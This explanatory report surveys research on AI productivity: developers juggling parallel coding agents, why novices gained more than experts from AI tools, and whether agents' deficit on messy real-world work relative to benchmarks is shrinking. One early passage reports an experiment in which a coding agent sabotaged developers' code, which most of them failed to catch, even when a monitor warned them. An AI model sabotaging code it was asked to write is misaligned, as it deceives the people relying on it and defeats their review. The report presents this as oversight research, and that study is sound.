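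All 14 reported extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. They forgot what they had told one agent while dealing with another, and later found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Most split the work so that no two agents would edit the same files. One who let agents overlap spent more time reconciling their changes than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. Parallel work therefore adds coordination time, which grows with the number of agents and the connections between their tasks.

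Better tools can reduce the human time that AI assistance takes. Researchers built a program that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the program, they finished 63% more tasks in the same time, ran about one more agent at their busiest and reported switching between tasks less. The program made agents easier to keep track of, but it did not make them easier to check, and the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong.

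In METR's transcripts, the staff member with the largest time savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. This is one person, who may also have chosen tasks that suited parallel work or had little value. METR still thinks its earlier trial may understate what AI can do, because developers in that trial worked on one issue at a time.

A lead agent can take over some of the coordination by dividing a task among subagents, which uses computing instead of a person's attention. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on building whole repositories. With Claude Opus 5.5 on ten tasks from one benchmark, the team averaged 95.5 and the single agent 90.7, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. The gain came from the hard tasks. Teams had larger setbacks than single agents when one edit broke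 code that other parts depended on, a problem much like that of the developer whose agents overlapped.

Coding agents write much faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5. Someone running three agents can keep up only by reading a small part of their output, and people who do this miss a lot. Long and colleagues also describe an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their code, most often because they had barely reviewed it. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

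## Why novices often gain more than experts

In most field experiments with the AI tools of 2020 to 2023, the weakest and newest workers gained the most, and the best workers gained little or nothing. Newer data on coding agents suggest the opposite for some kinds of work. Part of the disagreement is because "experienced" can mean that someone is good at a job, has done it for a long time, or knows a particular project well.

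### Support workers, consultants and developers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 people who provided technical support by chat for a large business software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. An AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's documentation. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

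The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Because the company had only two trainers, workers on the same team got access at different times, and the researchers compared those who had the assistant with those who didn't. Managers chose the order, which could bias the comparison, but a pilot that randomly gave about half of some 50 workers access had similar results.

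Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The researchers ranked workers by their speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction before they got access to the assistant. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the speed of the most skilled fifth didn't clearly change. The top group also solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customer satisfaction ratings fell slightly.

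Time in the job mattered separately from skill. With skill held constant, people in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while people with more than a year in the job solved no more than before. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

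Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, when they gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks designed to resemble the firm's daily work, productivity rose by 12% to 25%. *Who the Agent Rewards*, a guide to research on unequal gains, reports that the experiment had 758 participants, and that below-average consultants improved by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. The two kinds of task could look equally hard to a consultant, so consultants had to judge when to trust the model.

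The developers in the third study used the early, autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials from 2022 and 2023, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in all. Many of those who were offered Copilot never tried it, so the paper estimated the effect on people who used it because of the offer. They completed an estimated 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

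Only Microsoft supplied data on the developers' backgrounds. The researchers split its developers into two groups in three different ways.

| Microsoft developers divided by | Gain in pull requests, lower group | Gain, higher group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | +39% | +13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | +40% | +7% | 0.13 |
| Pull requests before the trial | +33% | +24% | 0.65 |

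The less experienced group gained more in every comparison, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If time at the company made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would still turn up about one time in five. The paper's abstract reports greater gains for less experienced developers without this caveat.

A simpler comparison of everyone offered Copilot with everyone not offered it does show a statistically clear gap. Pull requests rose by 15% among developers with shorter service and fell by 5% among the others. But newer developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot and keep using it, so this comparison can't separate how much they used the tool from how much it helped them.

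According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, experiments with professional writing, a law exam and a set programming task also found that weaker participants gained the most. These findings are all about earlier tools, which wrote suggestions for a person to accept or reject and, unlike the agents of 2026, could not carry out a long task alone.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why experts gain less, and each predicts something different.

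| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The tool passes on the best workers' habits | Weak workers start to work like strong ones, and keep some of the gain without the tool |
| Experts already work near the tool's level | Gains shrink as skill rises, and experts start to gain when the tool improves |
| Experts have tacit context that the tool lacks | Gains depend on familiarity with the work at hand, so a skilled person on a new project gains too |
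| Experts take longer to find fault with the output | Experts reject more of it and spend more time checking, while some of the novices' work turns out to be faulty |

The support company's assistant was almost bound to pass on good habits, because its makers trained it on the company's own chats and gave extra weight to those by top performers. For example, good support workers ask more questions before offering a solution, though nobody had written this down as a rule. After the company introduced the assistant, the least skilled workers' messages became more like those of the most skilled.

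When software outages took the assistant away for a few hours, workers who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than before they first had it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. This suggests that the longer-term users had learned from the assistant, since they would otherwise have returned to their old speed during the outages. The lasting gain appeared only among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough, and people who choose to follow advice may also be better at learning.

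The second explanation fits both the top support workers, who gained nothing from suggestions modelled on their own chats, and the results by topic. Chats about payroll and account access, half of the total, became about 10% shorter. Chats about moderately uncommon problems became 14% shorter, and those about the rarest problems 11% shorter. Workers had less practice with the uncommon problems, but the assistant's training data included enough of them to make it useful. So an expert can be near the tool's level on familiar work and well below it on problems they rarely see.

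If this explanation is right, the difference between novices' and experts' gains depends partly on when it is measured. GPT-4 helped above-average consultants in 2023, and a better model would help them more. Newer tools seemed to speed up the developers who returned for METR's second trial, whereas older tools had slowed them down. This fits the prediction, but METR does not trust the result.

Tacit context probably mattered little in the support chats. The assistant linked to the company's documentation, and each chat went to whoever was free, so nobody had a long history with a customer. The consultants all worked from the same briefs, so insider knowledge could hardly have mattered there either. The best evidence on tacit context is METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers most on the kinds of issue they knew best.

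Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* links tacit knowledge to the opposite conclusion, that experts can gain more. AI helps far less on non-routine work, such as a legal argument that no court has heard, and whether it helps at all depends on the user's expertise. Tacit knowledge can therefore reduce an expert's gain because the tool lacks it, but it can also increase the gain because the expert can spot the tool's mistakes. The net effect depends on the task.

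The evidence for the fourth explanation is mixed. At Microsoft, developers who had been more productive before the trial accepted 24.2% of Copilot's suggestions, and less productive ones accepted 25.9%, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The best support workers, if anything, seem to have checked too little. Over the following months, they took up the assistant's suggestions as readily as their colleagues did, even though their quality ratings fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these workers accepted adequate replies where they would otherwise have written better ones. This could eventually harm the assistant, which needs top workers' original answers to learn from.

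It is also unclear whether the novices' gains hide faulty work. Reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests from developers using Copilot about 10% more often. At Accenture, however, attempts to compile the code succeeded about 17% less often. The support workers solved a slightly larger share of problems on average, which suggests that the weaker ones weren't just closing chats faster.

### Cases where stronger workers gained more

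Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4. According to the latest version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

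The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference lay in which advice they followed. Suppose the adviser suggests several ways to raise sales, including a price cut. A shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. Cutting the price to 90 halves the profit on each item, so the shop has to sell twice as many just to earn the same. An owner who knows the customers can judge whether that will happen, and one who doesn't may take the advice because it sounds professional. (The example is invented, but it is the kind of choice that the adviser left to its users.)

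The support workers' assistant left them less to work out for themselves than the Kenyan owners had. It suggested replies for the chat in progress, based on what had worked with the same company's customers, and gave no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. Workers could also tell fairly quickly from the customer's next message whether a reply had helped. The Kenyan owners got general advice on open-ended problems and might not learn for months whether they had chosen well.

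Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent in the code editor Cursor. His data cover tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organisations, according to the trade publication LeadDev. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents* reports that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent arrived, and that developers accepted 6% more of its code for each standard deviation of additional experience. If the 6% is a relative increase, an acceptance rate of 50% would become 53%.

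Experienced developers also worked with the agent differently. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary of the same study, reports that with each standard deviation of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before any coding and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. Developers who planned first accepted more of the agent's code, whatever their experience.

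These differences are small, and acceptance rates don't measure time saved. Senior developers might accept more code because they describe jobs better or give the agent only jobs they expect it to do well. They might also have needed less time to write the same code themselves. The summaries give the rise in merged pull requests for whole organisations, so they don't show whether senior developers produced most of it. LeadDev does report that the rates of later fixes and reversals did not get worse, which makes careless acceptance a less likely explanation.

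Anthropic's data show a larger gap. *Who the Agent Rewards* cites the company's June 2026 analysis of coding sessions by about 235,000 people. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate or higher skill. Novices may have brought different tasks. Experienced people may also score higher partly because they test more often, if a verified success means that something like a passing test confirmed the result.

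In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise Python functions written by AI and applied it to 80 million contributions on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the functions contributed from the United States. The share was 41% for people who had just joined GitHub and 28% for the longest-standing users. Developers who moved to 30% AI use made 2.4% more commits than before.

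The June 2025 version of this study gives one average effect for everyone, so it doesn't show that veterans gain more, though people sometimes treat it as evidence that they do. If AI use had the same effect at every level of experience, commits would rise by about 3.3% for newcomers and 2.2% for veterans, because newcomers use it more. Veterans would gain more only if each AI-written function raised their output by more than about 1.5 times as much as it raised a newcomer's. The researchers expected heavier use by less experienced programmers to narrow the gap between junior and senior developers, other things being equal.

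### Suggestions and agents

*Who the Agent Rewards* offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that the best predictor of who gains is whether the tool recommends something for the user to accept or reject, or takes actions that the user has to check afterwards. Tools that recommend help novices most, and tools that act help experts.

An AI suggestion is short and arrives in the middle of the work. A novice support worker who doesn't know what to ask next gets a sensible question, and a novice programmer gets the line they would have searched for. Judging a suggestion takes seconds, and a bad one usually does limited damage. Experts already know the next step, so they save only typing time.

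An agent starts from a description of the whole job. The user has to know what result they want, which parts of the system the work will affect and what might go wrong, and then has to judge a large set of changes at the end. This is easier for someone who has done similar jobs by hand. Supervising the agent takes everyone time, but experts are more likely to find serious faults when they review its work.

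The acceptance rates support this account. With Copilot in 2022 and 2023, developers who had been at Microsoft longer accepted a slightly smaller share of suggestions than newer ones. With Cursor's agent, more experienced developers accepted more of its output. The comparison is loose because the first study measured years at one company and the second measured work experience across many companies.

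Experts can gain less than novices from an agent even if they succeed with it more often. Suppose a job takes an expert 60 minutes by hand and a novice 180, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes either of them 20 minutes. The agent succeeds 30% of the time for the expert and 15% for the novice, roughly as in Anthropic's data. If it fails, they do the job by hand.

| | Time by hand | Average time with the agent | Change in task time |
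|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60 minutes | 20 + 0.70 × 60 = 62 minutes | +3% |
| Novice who spots every failure | 180 minutes | 20 + 0.85 × 180 = 173 minutes | −4% |
| Novice who misses half the failures | 180 minutes | 20 + 0.425 × 180 = 96.5 minutes | −46% |

The novice in the second row gains more than the expert, even though the agent succeeds half as often, because each success saves three hours. In the third row, the novice seems to gain enormously, but more than 42% of the finished jobs are faulty. A study that counts completed jobs would find that agents help novices most, but it might find the opposite if it followed the work until somebody found the faults.

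The Kenyan result doesn't fit the reconciliation, because the adviser only made recommendations, so weak performers should have gained the most, but they did worse. The consultants' results don't fit either, since the same tool raised their scores on some tasks and lowered them on another. How much judgment a tool leaves to its user seems a better dividing line than whether it acts or only advises. Agents usually leave more judgment to the user than autocomplete does, but advice on running a business can leave even more, and an agent may leave very little if a reliable test can check its work.

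### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment that tests parts of this account in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Generative AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it disrupted the work of top performers, as the account predicts for a tool that supports people in the middle of a chat. It also did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, so there is no clear evidence that workers solved more of the underlying problems. A measure such as chats per hour could therefore overstate the gain for workers of any skill level.

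METR's first trial did not support the claim that agents favour experts, since its experienced developers lost time with AI. The claim could still be true if the agents of early 2025 were too weak for expert supervision to help. In the second trial, the new recruits seemed to save less time than the returning developers, even though the recruits' projects included smaller and less mature ones, where tacit context should matter less and AI should help more. This is the opposite of what the tacit-context explanation predicts, but selection effects and wide margins of error make it weak evidence.

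*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) covers three generations of tools, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compares people who adopted a tool with similar people who had not.

| Tools adopted | Cumulative rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive coding agents, which work alongside the user | 140% |
| Autonomous coding agents, which work alone | 180% |

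The 180% rise in commits came with only a 50% rise in the number of projects, so developers were making nearly twice as many commits per project. Agents have sped up writing code the most, and that is the step where novices used to be slowest. They have done less to speed up deciding what to build and whether it is ready, where experience matters more. This fits the idea that agents make judgment more valuable, but the figures are averages over all developers and can't show which developers gained.

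None of these studies randomly assigned agents to both novices and experts doing comparable work and then checked the quality of the results. So far, the claim that suggestion tools favour novices has much better support than the claim that agents favour experts. Several experiments support the first claim, though the differences measured at Microsoft are noisy. The evidence for the second is mostly acceptance and success rates from people who chose their own tasks.

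### Skill, tenure and familiarity

The studies also measure different things when they compare "experienced" workers with the rest.

| People studied | What separates the groups | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Support workers | Speed, solved problems and ratings; separately, months in the job | Skill and tenure, each measured separately |
| Consultants | Performance above or below average | Skill |
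| Microsoft developers | Time at the company, job level, earlier pull requests | Tenure, seniority and output |
| Kenyan business owners | Business results before the trial | Skill, mixed with luck and location |
| GitHub contributors | Years on GitHub | Tenure |
| Cursor users | Work experience | General experience |
| METR's developers | All had long experience, with varying knowledge of each kind of issue | Familiarity |

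Skill is how well someone does a kind of work, tenure is how long they have been in a job, and familiarity is how well they know a particular project, client or system. They usually rise together, but not always. A brilliant engineer in their first week at a company has high skill but no tenure or familiarity. A mediocre engineer who has looked after the same billing system for ten years has long tenure and high familiarity.

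The four explanations concern different traits. A tool that passes on good habits helps unskilled workers, and also newcomers who haven't picked up those habits yet. The argument that experts already work near the tool's level concerns skill at the particular task. The tacit-context explanation concerns familiarity with the project, and tenure matters there only because people learn a project by working on it. Finding general faults, such as security holes, takes skill, while finding code that breaks a rule only the team knows takes familiarity.

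Only the support study cleanly separates low skill from short tenure. Each went with larger gains when the researchers held the other constant. In Cui and colleagues' data, the gap in gains between developers with short and long tenure might reflect general ability, knowledge of Microsoft's code or the kind of work that senior staff do. Some senior developers spend much of their time on design, reviews and meetings, which autocomplete can't speed up.

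The developers in METR's first trial lost time with AI, except when they had to use something new to them, while skilled people elsewhere gained a good deal. Familiarity with the work may explain the difference. Daniotti and colleagues found that developers who used more AI also tried more software libraries that were new to them. A company that wants to know who will benefit from AI should therefore ask what each person is about to work on as well as how senior they are.

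Familiarity with a project can raise or lower the gain from using an agent. Someone who knows the project writes better instructions and checks the result faster, but can also do the job quickly without help. Researchers could weigh these effects by having the same developers work on their own project and on an unfamiliar one of similar size, doing some tasks in each with an agent and some without. Each developer's skill would be the same in both settings, so any difference in the gain would come from the project and how well they knew it.

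## Whether the penalty on messy work is shrinking

Agents get better at messy work every year, but they also get better at clean benchmark tasks, so improvement on messy work alone doesn't show that the gap is closing. The penalty is how much lower an agent's success rate is on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length. If the penalty stays constant, agents reach each level of performance on messy work a fixed time after they reach it on clean work. If it shrinks, that delay gets shorter, and if it grows, the delay gets longer even while agents improve at messy work.

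### From a penalty to a delay

The time-horizon curve converts a penalty into a delay. Suppose messiness cuts an agent's success rate from 50% to 30%. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 at 30%. With a slope β of 0.6 per doubling of task length, tasks would have to be 0.85/0.6 = 1.4 doublings shorter for the agent to get back to 50%. Its horizon on messy tasks is therefore 2^1.4, or about 2.7, times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents reach any given horizon on messy tasks about five months later than on clean ones. In general:

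delay = doubling time × log₂(clean horizon / messy horizon)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take about 18 months at the newer doubling time and 35 months at the older one of seven months. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay even if the ratio between the horizons stays the same.

The delay depends heavily on whether the two horizons grow at the same speed. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours on clean work, which doubles every 3.6 months, and a horizon of 1.2 hours on messy work.

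| Messy horizon doubles every | Time until it reaches 40 hours | Gap between the horizons by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 18-fold |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 7.2 months | 36 months | about 1,100-fold |

Raw success rates are a poor guide to which of these is happening. In the next table, the agent improves while the penalty stays fixed at 0.85 in log-odds.

| Success on clean tasks | Success on messy tasks | Difference |
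|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |

Although the penalty stays constant, the difference in percentage points widens and then almost vanishes. METR found that maintainers' acceptance of patches rose more slowly, in percentage points, than test scores did, but either a constant or a growing penalty could produce that result. For the same reason, the similar improvement on messier and cleaner tasks in the 2025 time-horizon paper is only rough evidence of a constant penalty.

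### The case that the gap is large and growing

In Naam's comparison at 80% reliability, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which would put real work 18 or 19 months behind benchmarks. He also estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

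He also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. He concludes that the best-known charts mislead people about AI's current level and growth rate.

The benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation. METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, and its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam instead uses horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale and has no unit of time. Converting it to hours means finding how horizons rose with the index among older models, then extending that relationship to models beyond METR's range. Small errors grow quickly in such a conversion. If a model is 20 points above the last reliable measurement, a rule of "ten times longer per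 10 points" lengthens the horizon 100-fold, while "ten times longer per 12 points" lengthens it 46-fold. (These numbers are invented.)

METR's November measurements provide a rough check on these ratios. They put the horizon at about a work week at 50% success, which implies 7 to 10 hours at 80%, since 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is three to four times that. If his company figures are the same in both comparisons, the benchmark horizon behind the 33-fold gap is about 6.6 hours, which is much closer to the implied range. The smaller ratios are therefore more believable than the ones above 100. Direct measurements are also subject to revision, as when a modelling correction that METR described in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

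The same ratio between two horizons can also represent different amounts of difficulty. Both company figures fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises on METR's tasks. If the same is true of real work, getting from 12 to 30 minutes takes little progress, and the remaining increase to 6.6 hours is 3.7 doublings, or 13 months instead of 18.

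### What the company figures can show about growth

The company side depends on what staff choose to delegate and on the level of reliability that Naam chose. OpenAI's published rates of unaided success on two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks show how much the reliability level matters. A curve through each month's two rates gives a horizon at any level of reliability, and the curves can either share a slope or each have their own.

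| Method | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

All four rows come from the same four success rates. With separate slopes and 80% reliability, the horizon hardly grows, and the gap seems to be widening fast. With a shared slope, the horizon doubles about as quickly as METR's benchmark horizons do. Two success rates per month are too few to show which assumption is right. But the 80% horizon with separate slopes describes tasks about a tenth as long as the midpoint of the shorter band, so it depends almost entirely on the slope. On METR's own data, Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a slope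 shared by all models predicts unseen results better than separate slopes do.

Naam's series covers different months, and he may have fitted it differently, but any 12-minute horizon inferred from much longer tasks has this weakness. The growing gap is therefore the least secure part of his case.

His critics also suggest that some delegated tasks are impossible, for example because the data no longer exist or the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon about fivefold but the 50% horizon only about 1.5-fold. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

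The gap also depends on whose hours define a task's length. If the companies count their own staff's hours, the gap could widen by another factor of 5 to 18, the ratio METR found between contractors and maintainers. Together with a fivefold effect from impossible tasks, this could account for the whole 33-fold gap. Neither effect should grow much over time, so a gap caused mostly by these two effects would stay roughly constant.

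Most of Naam's evidence also comes from two companies. A common objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of them, and Naam complains that Anthropic has published too little to tell. METR examined internal Anthropic data in November, and Newsroom America reports that the heavily redacted study found AI may be speeding up the company's progress by a factor of two. That figure measures the pace of research, so it doesn't show how long a task Anthropic's agents can reliably finish. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks, and the dispute is over how to interpret that.

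### The case for a constant gap

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores and the time-horizon curve to estimate horizons on nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve using a computer through its screen or a browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled at a similar rate. METR estimated that models were about two years behind on these tasks.

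The delay formula gives nearly the same answer. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each. If the gap stayed at 50-fold while the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, the delay would now be 20 months. A field can therefore be less than two years behind even if agents can manage only seconds or minutes of work in it.

But screen work isn't necessarily messy. In OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the instructions are fairly clear and a program checks the result. OSWorld found that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem that better tools might fix. METR also had only an overall score for each model on this benchmark, so it had to assume the slope of 0.6 and couldn't check whether longer tasks were harder. The result shows that a large gap can persist for a while without widening, but not that the gap on messy work does so.

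Cost is more directly linked to messiness. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve models' performance on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks cost more when they need a long run, expensive computing or a person to grade them. A company with $1 million to spend on practice can buy a million attempts at $1 each but only 2,000 at $500 each.

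This mechanism could produce a constant delay. Suppose one kind of task costs eight times as much per attempt as another, and companies double their training budgets for both every six months. The costlier kind then gets the same amount of practice 18 months later, after three doublings. If progress depends mainly on practice, both kinds improve at the same rate, with the costlier kind 18 months behind. The lag would shrink if AI graders made the costlier tasks cheaper to score, and grow if companies spent a rising share of their budgets on the cheaper ones.

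METR's one series from outside benchmarks points the other way. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, measured by how long it drives between failures. Software horizons that double every four months double three times a year, so the gap between the two would widen about fivefold annually. Driving is a special case because it involves physical hardware and severe consequences for mistakes, but this series measures real use, while METR's others are tests. METR says it doesn't know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in growth rate. It also says benchmark designers may pick fields where they expect progress soon, which would make the trends look faster than those in untested work.

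### Work that people grade

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) measured AI performance over time on more ordinary work. They took more than 6,000 text tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

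The yearly rise in the log-odds of success can be compared with other work, because multiplying the odds by a given factor counts as the same amount of progress at any success rate. If a benchmark's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, the log-odds on tasks of a fixed length rise by 2.0 a year.

| Work | Period | Success rate | Rise in log-odds per year |
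|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark tasks | 2026 | – | 2.0 |
| OpenAI staff tasks, 2 to 4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI staff tasks, 4 to 8 hours | March to October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 2.2 |
| Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 3.1 |
| Text tasks graded by workers | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 | 60% to 70% | 0.35 |

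The penalty appears to be shrinking on the freelance projects, but agents also got more time and better software during that period, and much of the work was visual, where they had started very far behind. On OpenAI's tasks, the penalty appears constant. Performance on the text tasks improved so slowly that the gap with benchmarks must have been growing, because benchmark horizons were already doubling every four to seven months in 2024 and 2025, a rise of 1.0 to 1.8 a year.

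The text series also has limitations. Some answers will fail however good the model is, because the task description is unclear or the evaluator is unusually strict. If 15% fail this way, success on the rest rose from 71% to 82%, a yearly gain of about 0.5, which is still slow. The workers also judged text that models produced without the tools and retries that helped agents elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues describe the trend as a rising tide, meaning steady improvement across many tasks, and find little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. If recent trends continue, they expect models to reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality.

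Mertens and colleagues' tasks are neither the messiest nor the longest in the table, so messiness alone can't explain AI's slow progress on them. The large spread in growth rates suggests that messy work doesn't carry a single penalty with a single trend.

### Why short tasks stay unautomated

In 2025, when the best AI model's time horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people were still needed for so many shorter tasks. Most emails, for example, take less than an hour to write, and models could already write them well. Epoch AI gave three main reasons, and each implies a different future for the gap between benchmark tasks and real-world work.

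Horizons depend heavily on the field. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, which would have been a poor guide to their ability to do office work. Software is a small part of the economy, and only about 35% of US work tasks can be done remotely. This variation implies no particular trend, since each field may catch up or stagnate independently.

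Another is reliability. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon is 4.9 below, and the 99% horizon is 7.7 below. At the current pace, a job that requires 95% reliability is therefore about 18 months behind the 50% horizon, and one that requires 99% is about 28 months behind. These delays stay constant as long as the slope and doubling time do. Epoch AI considers the objection that agents should only have to be as reliable as people, who also fail, but notes that many of the failures among METR's human testers came from boredom, missing expertise or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early.

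The last reason is that real tasks depend on context the agent may not have. One of Epoch AI's examples is an email offering a job and suggesting a chat. Writing a polite answer takes seconds, but the agent doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free. Another email follows up on a conversation that nobody recorded. Access to a calendar would show the agent when the recipient is free, but giving it the missing conversation might require routinely recording people, which would cause problems with privacy and social norms.

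Missing context can limit an agent's success rate. If 40% of someone's emails need a fact that only they know, an agent that can't ask will get at most 60% of them right. Once it reaches that limit, the gap widens as benchmark scores keep rising. If the agent can ask, or the person starts writing things down, the limit jumps. So this part of the penalty depends as much on how people organise their work as on how good the models are.

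Cotra gives another reason to expect agents to improve faster on some work than on other work. In March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, agents were already doing some extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. She estimated their horizon on such work at over 100 hours. Large projects often break into smaller pieces, so an agent that reliably handles 80-hour pieces might be able to complete a project of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a team rely on a shared understanding of the project that isn't written in the tickets. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. If she is right, agents will improve much faster on projects with a complete specification than on projects whose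 requirements are mostly in people's heads.

### Data that would separate the three

The most informative test would give every new model the same set of tasks, each in a clean and a messy version. Experts would grade both versions to the same standard without knowing which model did the work. If the difference in log-odds of success between the versions fell over successive models, the penalty would be shrinking. AM-Bench already pairs complete instructions with incomplete ones, so repeating it on successive models, with someone to answer the agents' questions, would be a start.

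Such a series needs many tasks. Near a 50% success rate, an estimate of log-odds from n tasks has a standard error of about 2/√n. Measuring how the penalty changes between two models takes four such estimates, one for each model on the messier tasks and one for each on the cleaner tasks, so the standard error of the change is about 4/√n. Halving the 0.85 penalty would be a change of about 0.42, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 350 tasks in each group. The 104 tasks in the 2025 messiness analysis, split in half, give a standard error of about 0.55, so even if a penalty that size disappeared completely, the change would be hard to distinguish from chance. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce the noise, but only if companies had not trained on those tasks in the meantime.

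Companies could supply a second series by rerunning a fixed sample of delegated tasks with each new model. Keeping the sample fixed would remove the effect of changes in what staff delegate, which matters because OpenAI describes its agents as handling "increasingly complex tasks" over 2026. The results should show success rates at several task lengths, including short ones, so that readers don't have to infer a 12-minute horizon from tasks that take several hours. They should also list the tasks that neither a model nor a person could finish.

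METR's fixed-task trial avoids the delegation problem in measuring how much time people save, but its only task had a clear score. Adding a second task, with a vague brief and a result that experts must judge, would show whether a newer model speeds up messy work by as much as the 1.8-fold gain in the pilot. If each new release brought a 1.8-fold gain on the clean task but only a 1.2-fold gain on the messy one, the gap in useful speed would be growing.
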